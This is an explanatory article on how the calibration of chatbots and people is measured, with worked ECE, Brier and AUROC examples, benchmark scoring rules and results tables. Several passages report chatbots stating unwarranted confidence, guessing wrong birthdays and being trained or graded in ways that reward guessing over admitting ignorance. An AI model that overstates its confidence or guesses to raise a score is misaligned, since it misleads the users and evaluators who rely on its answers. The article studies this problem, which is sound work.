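# Testing AI calibration on questions without a ready answer: future events, subjective judgements and ambiguous images

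## Confidence, calibration and what it means to lack a ground truth

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a person or system assigns to claims and how often those claims turn out to be true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain. Psychologists have tested people's calibration for decades, mostly with trivia questions. Since about 2022, researchers have run similar tests on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

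Every question in such a test needs a confidence and a ground truth. Confidence is the probability that a person or system assigns to its answer being right. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes two ways to measure a language model's confidence. The tester can ask the model to state its confidence as a number in its reply, or can read the probabilities that the model computes internally for each possible answer. The internal probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than the stated numbers do, but ordinary chatbot users see only the reply.

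Ground truth is the answer a tester uses to score a reply. For a trivia question, the tester can find it in a reference book. Many of the questions people ask AI systems have no answer to look up, such as who will win an election, whether a joke is funny, or what a blurred photograph shows.

### Four ways to lack a ground truth

Sometimes the answer does not exist yet. A tester can't score Friday's prediction of Sunday's football match until the match is over, but can then treat it exactly like a trivia answer. Events that happened after a model's knowledge cutoff (the date after which its training data hold nothing) are different, because people can already look up the answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of questions that a model should often decline to answer, classes questions about such events as "stale".

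Other questions have no single answer because people legitimately differ. Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, had crowd workers write 3,437 questions without a definitive answer, and their example of a subjective one is "How do you describe happiness?" Neither waiting nor learning more about the world would settle such a question. A tester can still collect the human response distribution, meaning the share of a group of people who chose each possible answer, and compare the system's reply with it, but this comparison does not mark the reply right or wrong.

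There is a right answer to what a rough sketch depicts, even though it may look like a matter of opinion. The person who drew it had a cat or a bridge in mind, but the lines may not show which. Kirichenko and colleagues give a more serious example, in which a dog's owner writes that the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. In both cases, a tester who knows the missing fact can score the reply, but the system being tested cannot work that fact out from what it is given.

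Some questions have answers that nobody will ever observe, or that will come too late to score the model's response. The collection by Amayuelas and colleagues includes counterfactuals, such as "What would happen if the US had lost the Independence War?", and unsolved problems, such as "Is there a physics theory that can explain everything?" These two kinds make up 1,005 of the 3,437 questions, about 29%. One of the collection's questions about the future, which stock will perform best over ten years, also belongs here in practice, because its answer will be known only long after people have stopped using the model that made the prediction.

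Both collections also contain questions with a false premise, which fall outside the four cases. The right reply to these is to reject the question, and they test something else.

Test results can depend heavily on the kind of question asked. Kirichenko and colleagues ran 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and counted how often each one abstained (declined to give a definite answer) when it should have. The models did well on questions whose answer nobody knows and struggled with all the other kinds. Rates ranged from near-perfect on one set of known unknowns to near zero on one set of medical questions. These models are all out of date now. The measure is also limited because abstaining doesn't give a probability. If a model is asked about Sunday's match, "I can't know that" is true but not much use, whereas a tester can later check an answer of "65%" against the results.

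### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Psychologists and statisticians divide uncertainty differently, into aleatory and epistemic. Aleatory uncertainty concerns something that cannot yet be known, such as the next toss of a coin. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on language models, points out that no extra context or training data would let a model predict a fair coin toss with better than 50% accuracy. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lacking knowledge that exists, as when someone is unsure of the capital of California but could look it up.

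*Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ulkumen, 2011) opens with the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, which involved both epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. President Obama later described the evidence that bin Laden was living there as "a 55/45 situation". That uncertainty was epistemic, since bin Laden was either in the building or not. The uncertainty about whether the operation would succeed was largely aleatory. If the same troops had flown the same mission several times, some attempts would have failed because of mechanical problems or bad luck. But the odds of success also rested on assumptions that might have been wrong, so they involved some epistemic uncertainty too.

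Uncertainty due to chance can become uncertainty due to ignorance as time passes, even if the odds stay the same. Suppose an urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Before an experimenter draws a ball, its colour is a matter of chance. Once she has drawn it and closed her hand around it, the colour is fixed but unknown, and the odds are still fifty-fifty. Fox and Ulkumen describe an experiment by Robinson and colleagues in which children aged four to six treated these two situations differently. The children had to catch a coloured block that would come through one of two doors. If the experimenter had not yet drawn the block, most children put a tray under each door. If the experimenter had drawn it and was hiding it, most put a tray under only one.

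Most real questions mix epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, with aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. The result of a football match depends on the relative strength of the teams, which an expert can know fairly well, and on chance, such as an odd bounce in the last minute. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, therefore treat the distinction as a matter of how people see an event, not as a property of the event itself. They asked 75 basketball fans about upcoming games. Fans who read only that the Chicago Bulls would play the Detroit Pistons on March 21 put the Bulls' chances at 72% on average. Fans who also read the dates of two other games between the same teams put the Bulls' chances in the March 21 game at 63%. The second wording nudged people to think of the game as one of a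 series, in which the better team sometimes loses. This effect of wording is a small concern for anyone who writes test questions about future events.

The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is even harder to draw with language models. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, collected the definitions in use and found that they contradict one another even in toy cases. Suppose training has left a system with two hypotheses, one that an event is certain to happen and one that it is certain not to. The system's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but very low if it means how many hypotheses remain. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments with image classifiers in which the standard estimates of the two uncertainties were almost interchangeable, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. In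 a conversation, uncertainty can also move from one category to the other because the model can ask for missing information. The right dose for a dog, for example, looks irreducibly uncertain until the model asks what the dog weighs.

Uncertainty about what a rough sketch shows can be classed as either epistemic or aleatory. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), which compared the confidence of chatbots and people across five kinds of question, counts guessing at sketches as primarily epistemic, alongside trivia. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, counts ambiguity in what a user writes as aleatory because even a perfect model could not resolve it. By that reasoning, an ambiguous drawing would be aleatory too. Both positions are defensible, because the person who drew the picture knows the answer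 but the viewer cannot get it from the picture. The two terms are therefore good for describing roughly where doubt comes from, but when sorting test questions it is safer to ask whether, when and against what a tester can score the reply.

### The measures, worked through on ten answers

Suppose a system answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence on five of them and gets four right. It states 60% confidence on the other five and gets three right.

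Mean confidence is (5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.75. Accuracy, the share of right answers, is 7/10 = 0.70. Overconfidence is the first minus the second when the difference is positive, so this system is overconfident by 5 percentage points. (When accuracy is the higher of the two, the word is underconfidence.)

Strictly speaking, calibration asks for more than agreement between two averages. Among all answers with a stated confidence of *p*, the share of right ones should be *p*, for every value of *p*:

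$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

The most common measure of how far a system falls short of this, according to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), is the expected calibration error, or ECE. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) gives the usual recipe. Sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, and average the gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

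$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers and *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number in group *m*. Accuracy in the 90% group is 4/5 = 0.80, a gap of 0.10. Accuracy in the 60% group is 3/5 = 0.60, a gap of 0. Each group holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

An ECE from a handful of questions mostly reflects luck, so that 0.05 is weak evidence about the system's calibration. With five answers in a group, accuracy can only move in steps of 20 points, so even a perfectly calibrated system would miss 90% by at least ten points. If the system had got all five right, the ECE would still be 0.05, but because of underconfidence.

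The Brier score works answer by answer, without groups. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, which is the form that University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A right answer at 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong one 0.9² = 0.81. At 60%, a right answer scores 0.16 and a wrong one 0.36. The total is 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 2.05, so the average over the ten answers is 0.205. The single confident mistake adds 0.81 of the 2.05. A system that gave 50% every time would score 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

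The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a way to grade forecasters that would not tempt them to misstate their beliefs. His original version adds up the squared differences for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice the figure used here. A score of 0.41 therefore means different things in the two versions, and readers should check which one was used.

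Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Despite the name nobody needs to draw a curve to understand it. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer got higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. The ten answers contain seven right and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs:

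- The four right answers at 90% beat the two wrong answers at 60%: 8 points.
- The same four tie with the one wrong answer at 90%: 4 ties, 2 points.
- The three right answers at 60% lose to the wrong answer at 90%: 0 points.
- The same three tie with the two wrong answers at 60%: 6 ties, 3 points.

That is 13 points out of 21, or about 0.62. Psychologists often call calibration "absolute accuracy", and discrimination "relative accuracy", "resolution" or "sensitivity". Cash and colleagues also use a cruder measure, which they call calibration error. They ask how many questions in the whole set the person or chatbot expects to get right, and take the absolute difference between that number and the true one. If the system above had guessed eight out of ten, its calibration error would be one.

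The measures can give very different results. Every system in the table gets seven out of ten questions right, and only the confidence differs.

| Stated confidence | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five answers (four right), 60% on five (three right) | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 70% on all ten | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 90% on five answers (three right), 60% on five (four right) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.265 | 0.38 |
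| 95% on the seven right answers, 85% on the three wrong ones | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.219 | 1.00 |

The system that says 70% every time is stating the base rate, the overall frequency of right answers. It is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate between right and wrong answers, so a user can't tell which three to distrust. Tannenbaum and colleagues describe the same case, a baseball fan who gives every team a 50% chance of winning. The system that says 95% or 85% is very overconfident, but anyone who noticed that it gives 85% only to wrong answers could sort its answers without error. The two systems have almost the same Brier score, 0.210 and 0.219.

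The near-tie is no accident of the numbers, since the Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination. With answers grouped by stated confidence, it splits exactly into three terms:

$$\text{Brier} = \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}) \;-\; \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(\text{acc}_m - \bar{o})^2 \;+\; \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m)^2$$

Here $\bar{o}$ is overall accuracy. The first term is the score for always stating the base rate, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in this example. The second term subtracts an amount for how well the system separates its better answers from its worse ones, and the third adds a penalty for poor calibration. For the original ten answers, the total is 0.21 − 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.205. Because the first term depends on accuracy, raw Brier scores are not comparable between an easy set of questions and a hard one. At 95% accuracy, always stating the base rate gives a score of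 0.0475 with no skill at telling answers apart.

The third row of the table has the same mean confidence and accuracy as the first, and so the same 5 points of overconfidence. But its confidence tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, which the averages conceal. Real systems can also do well on one measure and badly on another. Steyvers and Peters show that the old model GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.778, well above chance, on a set of multiple-choice questions but was still overconfident.

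### The claim, and what would count for or against it

In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's news article on the study by Cash and colleagues, Bittel quotes the co-author Danny Oppenheimer on why the researchers did not just ask for facts. Had they asked for the population of London, he says, the chatbot would have looked it up online, got it exactly right and shown "a perfect confidence calibration". According to Bittel, questions about future events and "more subjective topics", such as what a hand-drawn picture was meant to show, revealed weaknesses in the chatbots' confidence. The general claim is that questions without a ready answer expose weaknesses in a system's confidence that trivia questions do not.

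The claim is plausible, but the London example favours it because the question is easy and the imagined chatbot has a search engine. The same chatbot might do just as badly on an obscure fact with search switched off. The sketches also weren't subjective in the sense that people could legitimately disagree about them, since every drawing had a target and the researchers counted hits.

Testing the claim that questions without a ready answer themselves make a system's calibration or discrimination worse would require one system, tested at one time and in one answer format, on trivia and on future events or sketches that it gets right about equally often. If its calibration or discrimination were clearly worse on the questions without a ready answer, the type of question would explain the difference. A gap that disappears once the questions are equally hard, or that appears only between an older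 model and a newer one, would count against the claim. A gap in the opposite direction would count against it even more.

People, by contrast, were more overconfident about general knowledge than about upcoming professional basketball games in a 1987 experiment by Ronis and Yates, which Fox and Ulkumen describe. Participants claimed complete certainty more than 15 times as often on the general knowledge questions. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite several studies with the same result. They suggest that people give more extreme probabilities to things they regard as knowable, which makes overconfidence worse where people already lean towards it.

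Language models may not judge their confidence the way people do. A person who notices that a name won't come to mind can lower her confidence, but Cash and colleagues presume that language models lack such cues. If so, models might judge their confidence on trivia less accurately than people do. In their data, the chatbots told their right answers from their wrong ones at least as well as people did on future events, but results on sketches and trivia were more mixed. The researchers call this pattern highly speculative because they ran the trivia and sketch studies later, on newer models.

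Truly subjective questions have no right answers, so testing a chatbot's confidence on them requires a different kind of evidence. *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a teaching column from the Association for Psychological Science, suggests that students ask a chatbot two questions on established topics (for example, whether Wilhelm Wundt started the first psychology laboratory) and two on topics still under debate (for example, whether watching television before bed disturbs sleep), then plot its confidence against "estimated accuracy". Students can look up whether the chatbot is right about Wundt, but they have to guess its accuracy on television, and on a question of taste there would be no accuracy to guess. A chatbot that states 95% confidence on a question that divides people evenly may well have a fault, but it isn't overconfident in the sense defined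 above, because there is no accuracy to subtract from the 95%. To show the fault, a tester would have to survey people on the same question.

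## What factual trivia reveals and what it hides

Writers of good trivia questions remove most of what makes other questions hard to score. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of how language models recall facts, sets out the usual requirements: the question must be unambiguous, specify the type of answer and level of detail required, and have exactly one correct answer, which must stay the same over time. These rules exclude the questions about Sunday's football match, the description of happiness and the dog of unknown weight.

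A tester can score the remaining questions within minutes and use thousands of them, which makes measurements of calibration much more reliable. When accuracy is near 50%, luck typically moves the measured accuracy by about 5 percentage points with 100 questions, but by less than 1 point with 6,000.

Exact scoring takes more work than it seems. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in late 2024, quickly became a standard test. Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google reviewed it for *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) and kept 1,000 questions. They found 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and many "correct" answers that other sources contradicted. They dropped questions with conflicting sources and replaced exact figures with acceptable ranges. Over those steps, the score of Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0 to 58.4, though the model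 had not changed. In a calibration test, faulty answer keys distort results most where stated confidence is highest. If 4% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that knows every fact and always states 100% will look 4 points overconfident.

### How a model comes to be calibrated on facts

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picking one at random according to those probabilities. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model to make real text more probable. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

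This penalty discourages overconfidence. Suppose the model cannot tell a group of passages apart, and the likeliest name is the true continuation in 70% of them. If the model gives that name probability *q* and the only alternative 1 − *q*, its average penalty is

$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The penalty is smallest at *q* = 0.7, where it is 0.61, compared with 0.76 at *q* = 0.9. Training therefore pushes the probability of a continuation towards the rate at which it occurs in the data. A date that thousands of texts repeat, such as Einstein's birthday, gets a probability close to 1. If the model has seen almost nothing about a person, it spreads its probability over many dates.

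But the probability of a token differs from the probability of an answer, because a model can word the same answer in different ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures confidence by asking a model the same question 50 times and grouping the replies by meaning. If 35 of the 50 replies amount to "Paris", the model's semantic confidence is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if, across all questions with 70% semantic confidence, its most common answer is right 70% of the time.

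Nobody trains models for this directly, so Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why it happens anyway:

1. Suppose a model has 70% semantic confidence on some questions but gets only 60% of them right. Lowering the probability of every phrasing of its favourite answer on those questions would reduce its training penalty. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help.
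2. Pretraining should already have made any such adjustment that is easy to learn.
3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. It has to start shifting probabilities at the first token, before it has settled on a phrasing.

The researchers fully prove only the first step. For the other two, they prove weaker versions and rely on experiments. They ran more than 650 evaluations on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, using models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Nearly all the base models, those with pretraining only, were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. Calibration error did not depend on accuracy, so a model that can answer very few questions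 can still be calibrated, provided its answers vary widely on the questions it can't answer.

Earlier research used other measures, such as p(true), which Steyvers and Peters credit to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, published by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022. The model answers a question, then the tester asks it separately whether that answer is true and takes the probability the model gives to "true" as its confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found no such improvement with size for semantic confidence, so results from one measure may not carry over to the other.

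### What later training does to confidence

Chatbots are base models that have been trained further, often on people's preferences between replies or on rewards for good results. These methods don't necessarily preserve calibration. Suppose that in the 70/30 case the model gets one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. If it gives the likelier answer with probability *q*, its expected reward is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*). This is highest when *q* = 1, so the best strategy is to give the likelier answer every time. Asked the same question 50 times, the model would give the same answer 50 times. Its semantic confidence would be 100%, but it would be right on only 70% of such questions.

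OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), fit this account. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning (training on rewards) and less so afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. The base version was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version with extra training on example conversations, which uses the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining. The third version, which was also trained on preferences, was badly miscalibrated. The kind of training target seems to matter more than the amount of training, although three versions of a single old model are weak evidence for current systems.

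Human preferences probably make the problem worse. Steyvers and Peters cite evidence that people who judge AI replies are biased against those that express uncertainty, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that preference training rewards confident replies whether or not they are right.

Reasoning before answering can also disturb calibration, sometimes in the other direction. When Nakkiran and colleagues let base models work through mathematics problems step by step, the models became underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality. This is consistent with the theory, because a model can't predict which answer it will reach before doing the calculation. Step-by-step reasoning did not harm calibration on the factual questions in the same way.

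When a chatbot writes "I'm 90% sure", the "90" is another token that it predicts from the preceding text. Pretraining bases that number on what people tend to write in such places, and preference training adjusts it towards what raters like. Neither involves checking it against the share of 50 replies that would agree. Steyvers and Peters mention that discrimination improved with fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) that rewards a model for conveying its uncertainty accurately. Without such training, there is no strong reason to expect the stated number to match the model's semantic confidence.

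Kalai and colleagues give an example of the mismatch. They asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. The differences between the replies showed that they were guesses, but a user who asked once would have seen a date with no sign of uncertainty.

### Grading that rewards guessing

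Kalai and colleagues offer two explanations for confident falsehoods like these, one for each stage of training. The first concerns pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not seen. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how much remains unseen from the share of observations seen exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

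Calibration does not prevent these errors. A base model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates may be perfectly calibrated, but it still has to write one of them. A system could avoid all errors by answering only from a fixed database and writing "I don't know" to everything else, but it would then be a poor model of ordinary text.

The second explanation concerns later training and the tests that developers try to do well on. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while declining to answer has none. If two models know the same facts but only one always guesses when unsure, that model will rank higher. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth,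 WildBench, gave partial credit. Letting a model use a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn the point when the search finds nothing.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose chance of being right is *p* gains on average from answering if

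$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. A target of 0.5 makes a mistake cost 1 point, and a target of 0.9 makes it cost 9. (For 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.) By running the same questions at several targets, a tester can check whether a model declines when it should, without asking it for a percentage. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration.

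The reasoning about incentives is sound, but it doesn't establish how much of the overconfidence in today's models comes from grading. Kalai and colleagues surveyed scoring rules but did not train the same model under two of them and compare the results. The Mistral-7B comparison points to another cause, since the version that lost its calibration had trained on preferences between replies, not exam scores. Better grading would not remove that cause. Kalai and colleagues also concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A reply can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant.

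Some scores that appear to discourage guessing do so only weakly. SimpleQA Verified uses the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, so an extra guess raises the score, on average, whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result in the 2025 paper, at 55.6, and would have gained on average from any guess with more than about a 28% chance of being right.

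### Scoring knowledge and the willingness to decline

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises mistakes more heavily. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system writes the questions from authoritative sources. The models have no search engine, and the instructions tell them to answer only if confident. The main score is

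$$100 \times \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

so declining costs nothing and a mistake cancels out a right answer. A second measure, the "hallucination rate", is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right.

At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. GPT-5 at its high setting answered more questions correctly, 39% against 36%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest instead of declining. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Even the most cautious model tested attempted 42% of the questions.

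Scores rose quickly during 2026. In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 57%, but ranked third on the main score, with 20 points. These figures imply that it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and declined very few. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

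Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly of any model on the new version, at 68%. Its main score implies that it gets about 22% wrong, roughly two thirds of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it gets about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Its lead therefore comes from declining more often when it would have been wrong. But the hallucination rate means little on its own. In September, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined almost everything it did not know.

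This partly meets the request of Kalai and colleagues, who wanted penalties for mistakes in the rankings that developers already watch. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests behind the company's main index. But the test's instructions do not state a confidence target. Answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%, yet a model told only to answer "if confident" could reasonably use a threshold of 60% or 90%. The benchmark also collects no probabilities, so it cannot give an ECE or a Brier score. A high score can come from wide knowledge, good judgement about when to decline, or both.

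The results still count against a strong version of the claim that trivia hides weaknesses. Oppenheimer's example was the population of London, which a chatbot can look up. Without a search engine, even the models with the most factual knowledge give many wrong answers to specialist questions when they could have declined to answer. However, Jackson and colleagues selected questions that models found hard, which can itself make models look more overconfident.

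### A memorised fact and a coming election

Even hard trivia mostly tests recall, by design. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test that includes a question only if Wikipedia supports the answer, to make it likely that the fact was in the model's training data. This criterion is fair for measuring memory, but the test therefore doesn't show how the model sets its confidence when it has no answer to recall.

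Leaked test questions are a separate problem, because a model trained on the questions and their answers can be both right and confident on them without being well calibrated on anything new. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the others private, which allows a check. Across 86 models, scores on the two sets correlated at 0.991, and the public scores were on average 0.2 points lower, whereas memorised answers should have made them higher. This check can't rule out leakage in older sets such as TriviaQA, whose answers have been online since 2017.

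A model's familiarity with a subject is a good predictor of whether it will answer trivia about that subject correctly. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom make mistakes about facts that texts mention often. A model could therefore separate its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well just by being sure about famous people and unsure about obscure ones, and a trivia test would reward it for this.

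Answering trivia also requires little weighing of evidence. Haas and colleagues used a language model to sort their 1,000 questions and found that 3.7% required reasoning, such as subtracting one date from another, and 7.3% required several steps. A typical question asks on what day the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born. A model that hasn't learned the one correct answer, 24 June 1896, has to guess.

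Suppose a chatbot states 95% confidence in two answers, Einstein's birthday and the winner of next year's presidential election. Its confidence about the birthday is justified if many texts agree on the date and the chatbot is right about 95% of the time on facts with similar support. No text contains the winner of the election, and both candidates are famous, so familiarity doesn't help the chatbot choose between them. To justify 95%, it would need to know how far ahead the favourite is and how often candidates with a similar lead that long before the vote went on to lose. If 3 out of 20 lost, a sensible estimate starts at 85% and might then move up or down because of something particular to this race, such as unreliable polls. A thousand more articles reporting that the favourite is ahead should barely change it.

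Agreement between repeated answers can mislead here too. Asked 50 times who will win an election, a chatbot may name the favourite every time, which gives a semantic confidence of 100% for an event with an 85% chance. Nakkiran and colleagues claim semantic calibration only for questions that resemble the training data. In their view, models may be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA because it does not meet that condition. Its questions are about common misconceptions, so the answer that people repeat most is often false. Models might be better calibrated on elections, because they have read about hundreds of past races and their results and may have learned how often a lead holds. To find out, a tester has to ask about many races whose results the model cannot have read.

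## The same test on five kinds of question

In the winter of 2023–24, Cash and colleagues asked chatbots about football games and the Oscars before anyone knew the results. Over the following year they ran similar tests with rough sketches, hard trivia and unpublished facts about one university. People answered the same questions in every test. The paper, published in *Memory & Cognition* in July 2025, found that the chatbots misjudged their performance most on sketches and on facts that somebody already knew. That doesn't fit well with the claim, which grew out of publicity for the paper, that questions about the future expose weaknesses in a chatbot's confidence.

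### What people and chatbots had to do

In all five tests, participants answered a series of questions, gave a confidence for each answer, and afterwards estimated how many they had got right. The researchers used the confidence in single answers to measure discrimination and the estimated total to measure calibration. They entered everything by hand in the chatbots' ordinary chat windows, using the best free version at the time. Human participants earned a cent or two for each right answer and a few cents more for an accurate estimate.

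For football, about 50 new participants a week predicted the winner of every National Football League game in the last ten weeks of the regular season. They saw where each game would take place, each team's record and its earlier results. The chatbots got the earlier results as a spreadsheet and made one set of predictions a week. ChatGPT would not read the spreadsheet in the final week, so there are nine weeks of predictions from ChatGPT and ten from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

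The Oscar predictions all date from 9 March 2024, the day before the ceremony. Participants picked a winner from five nominees in each of nine categories. They had a summary of each film, its review scores and its box-office takings.

The sketches came from a version of Pictionary. Five amateur artists each drew the same 25 words, spending 20 seconds on each drawing, and each participant saw only one artist's drawings. Participants practised on five drawings, learning the right answer to each, and then guessed another 20 without feedback. They had 15 seconds for each drawing.

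The trivia questions concerned public facts that are tedious to look up. In one, the researchers told participants that 522 baseball players hit at least one home run in the 2024 season, and asked whether more or fewer than 75 of them hit exactly one. (The number was 69.) For the last test, the researchers got unpublished records from an unnamed private university in the American Midwest and sent a student to note prices in its bookstore. They asked, for example, whether the women's basketball team had higher grades than the men's, and whether the most expensive jacket in the shop cost more than $125. Participants gave separate estimates for three rounds of ten questions, and the researchers added these estimates together.

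The table gives scores and estimates as percentages of the questions asked, so the five tests can be compared. The football and Oscar tests had no estimate beforehand. A run is one chatbot going through all the questions once, except in football, where it is one week.

| Questions | Who answered | Right (%) | Estimate before (%) | Estimate after (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Football:** 12–16 games a week, two teams each; Nov 2023–Jan 2024 | 502 people | 60.6 | – | 58.7 | 0.52 |
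| | ChatGPT-3.5, 9 runs | 66.4 | – | 67.1 | 0.55 |
| | Bard, 10 runs | 56.7 | – | 65.7 | 0.60 |
| **Oscars:** 9 categories, five nominees each; Mar 2024 | 106 people | 40.6 | – | 47.7 | 0.58 |
| | ChatGPT-3.5, 15 runs | 57.8 | – | 64.8 | 0.75 |
| | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 15 runs | 68.1 | – | 68.1 | 0.58 |
| **Sketches:** 20 drawings, free guess; May–June 2024 | 164 people | 61.9 | 65.5 | 64.4 | 0.79 |
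| | ChatGPT-4, 30 runs | 62.5 | 66.2 | 80.4 | 0.76 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 30 runs | 4.7 | 50.2 | 72.0 | 0.74 |
| **Trivia:** 22 questions, more or fewer; Jan–Feb 2025 | 110 people | 52.4 | 50.7 | 44.0 | 0.50 |
| | ChatGPT-4o, 100 runs | 62.8 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 100 runs | 44.6 | 67.1 | 74.9 | 0.62 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 100 runs | 73.5 | 64.1 | 68.5 | 0.65 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5, 100 runs | 59.8 | 67.1 | 62.2 | 0.48 |
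| **University facts:** 30 questions, higher or lower; Mar 2025 | 110 people | 51.5 | 59.9 | 55.7 | 0.52 |
| | ChatGPT-4o, 100 runs | 54.3 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 0.54 |
| | Gemini Flash 2.0, 100 runs | 55.6 | 59.2 | 67.5 | 0.58 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 100 runs | 64.3 | 63.1 | 67.5 | 0.52 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5, 100 runs | 47.0 | 60.1 | 58.3 | 0.54 |
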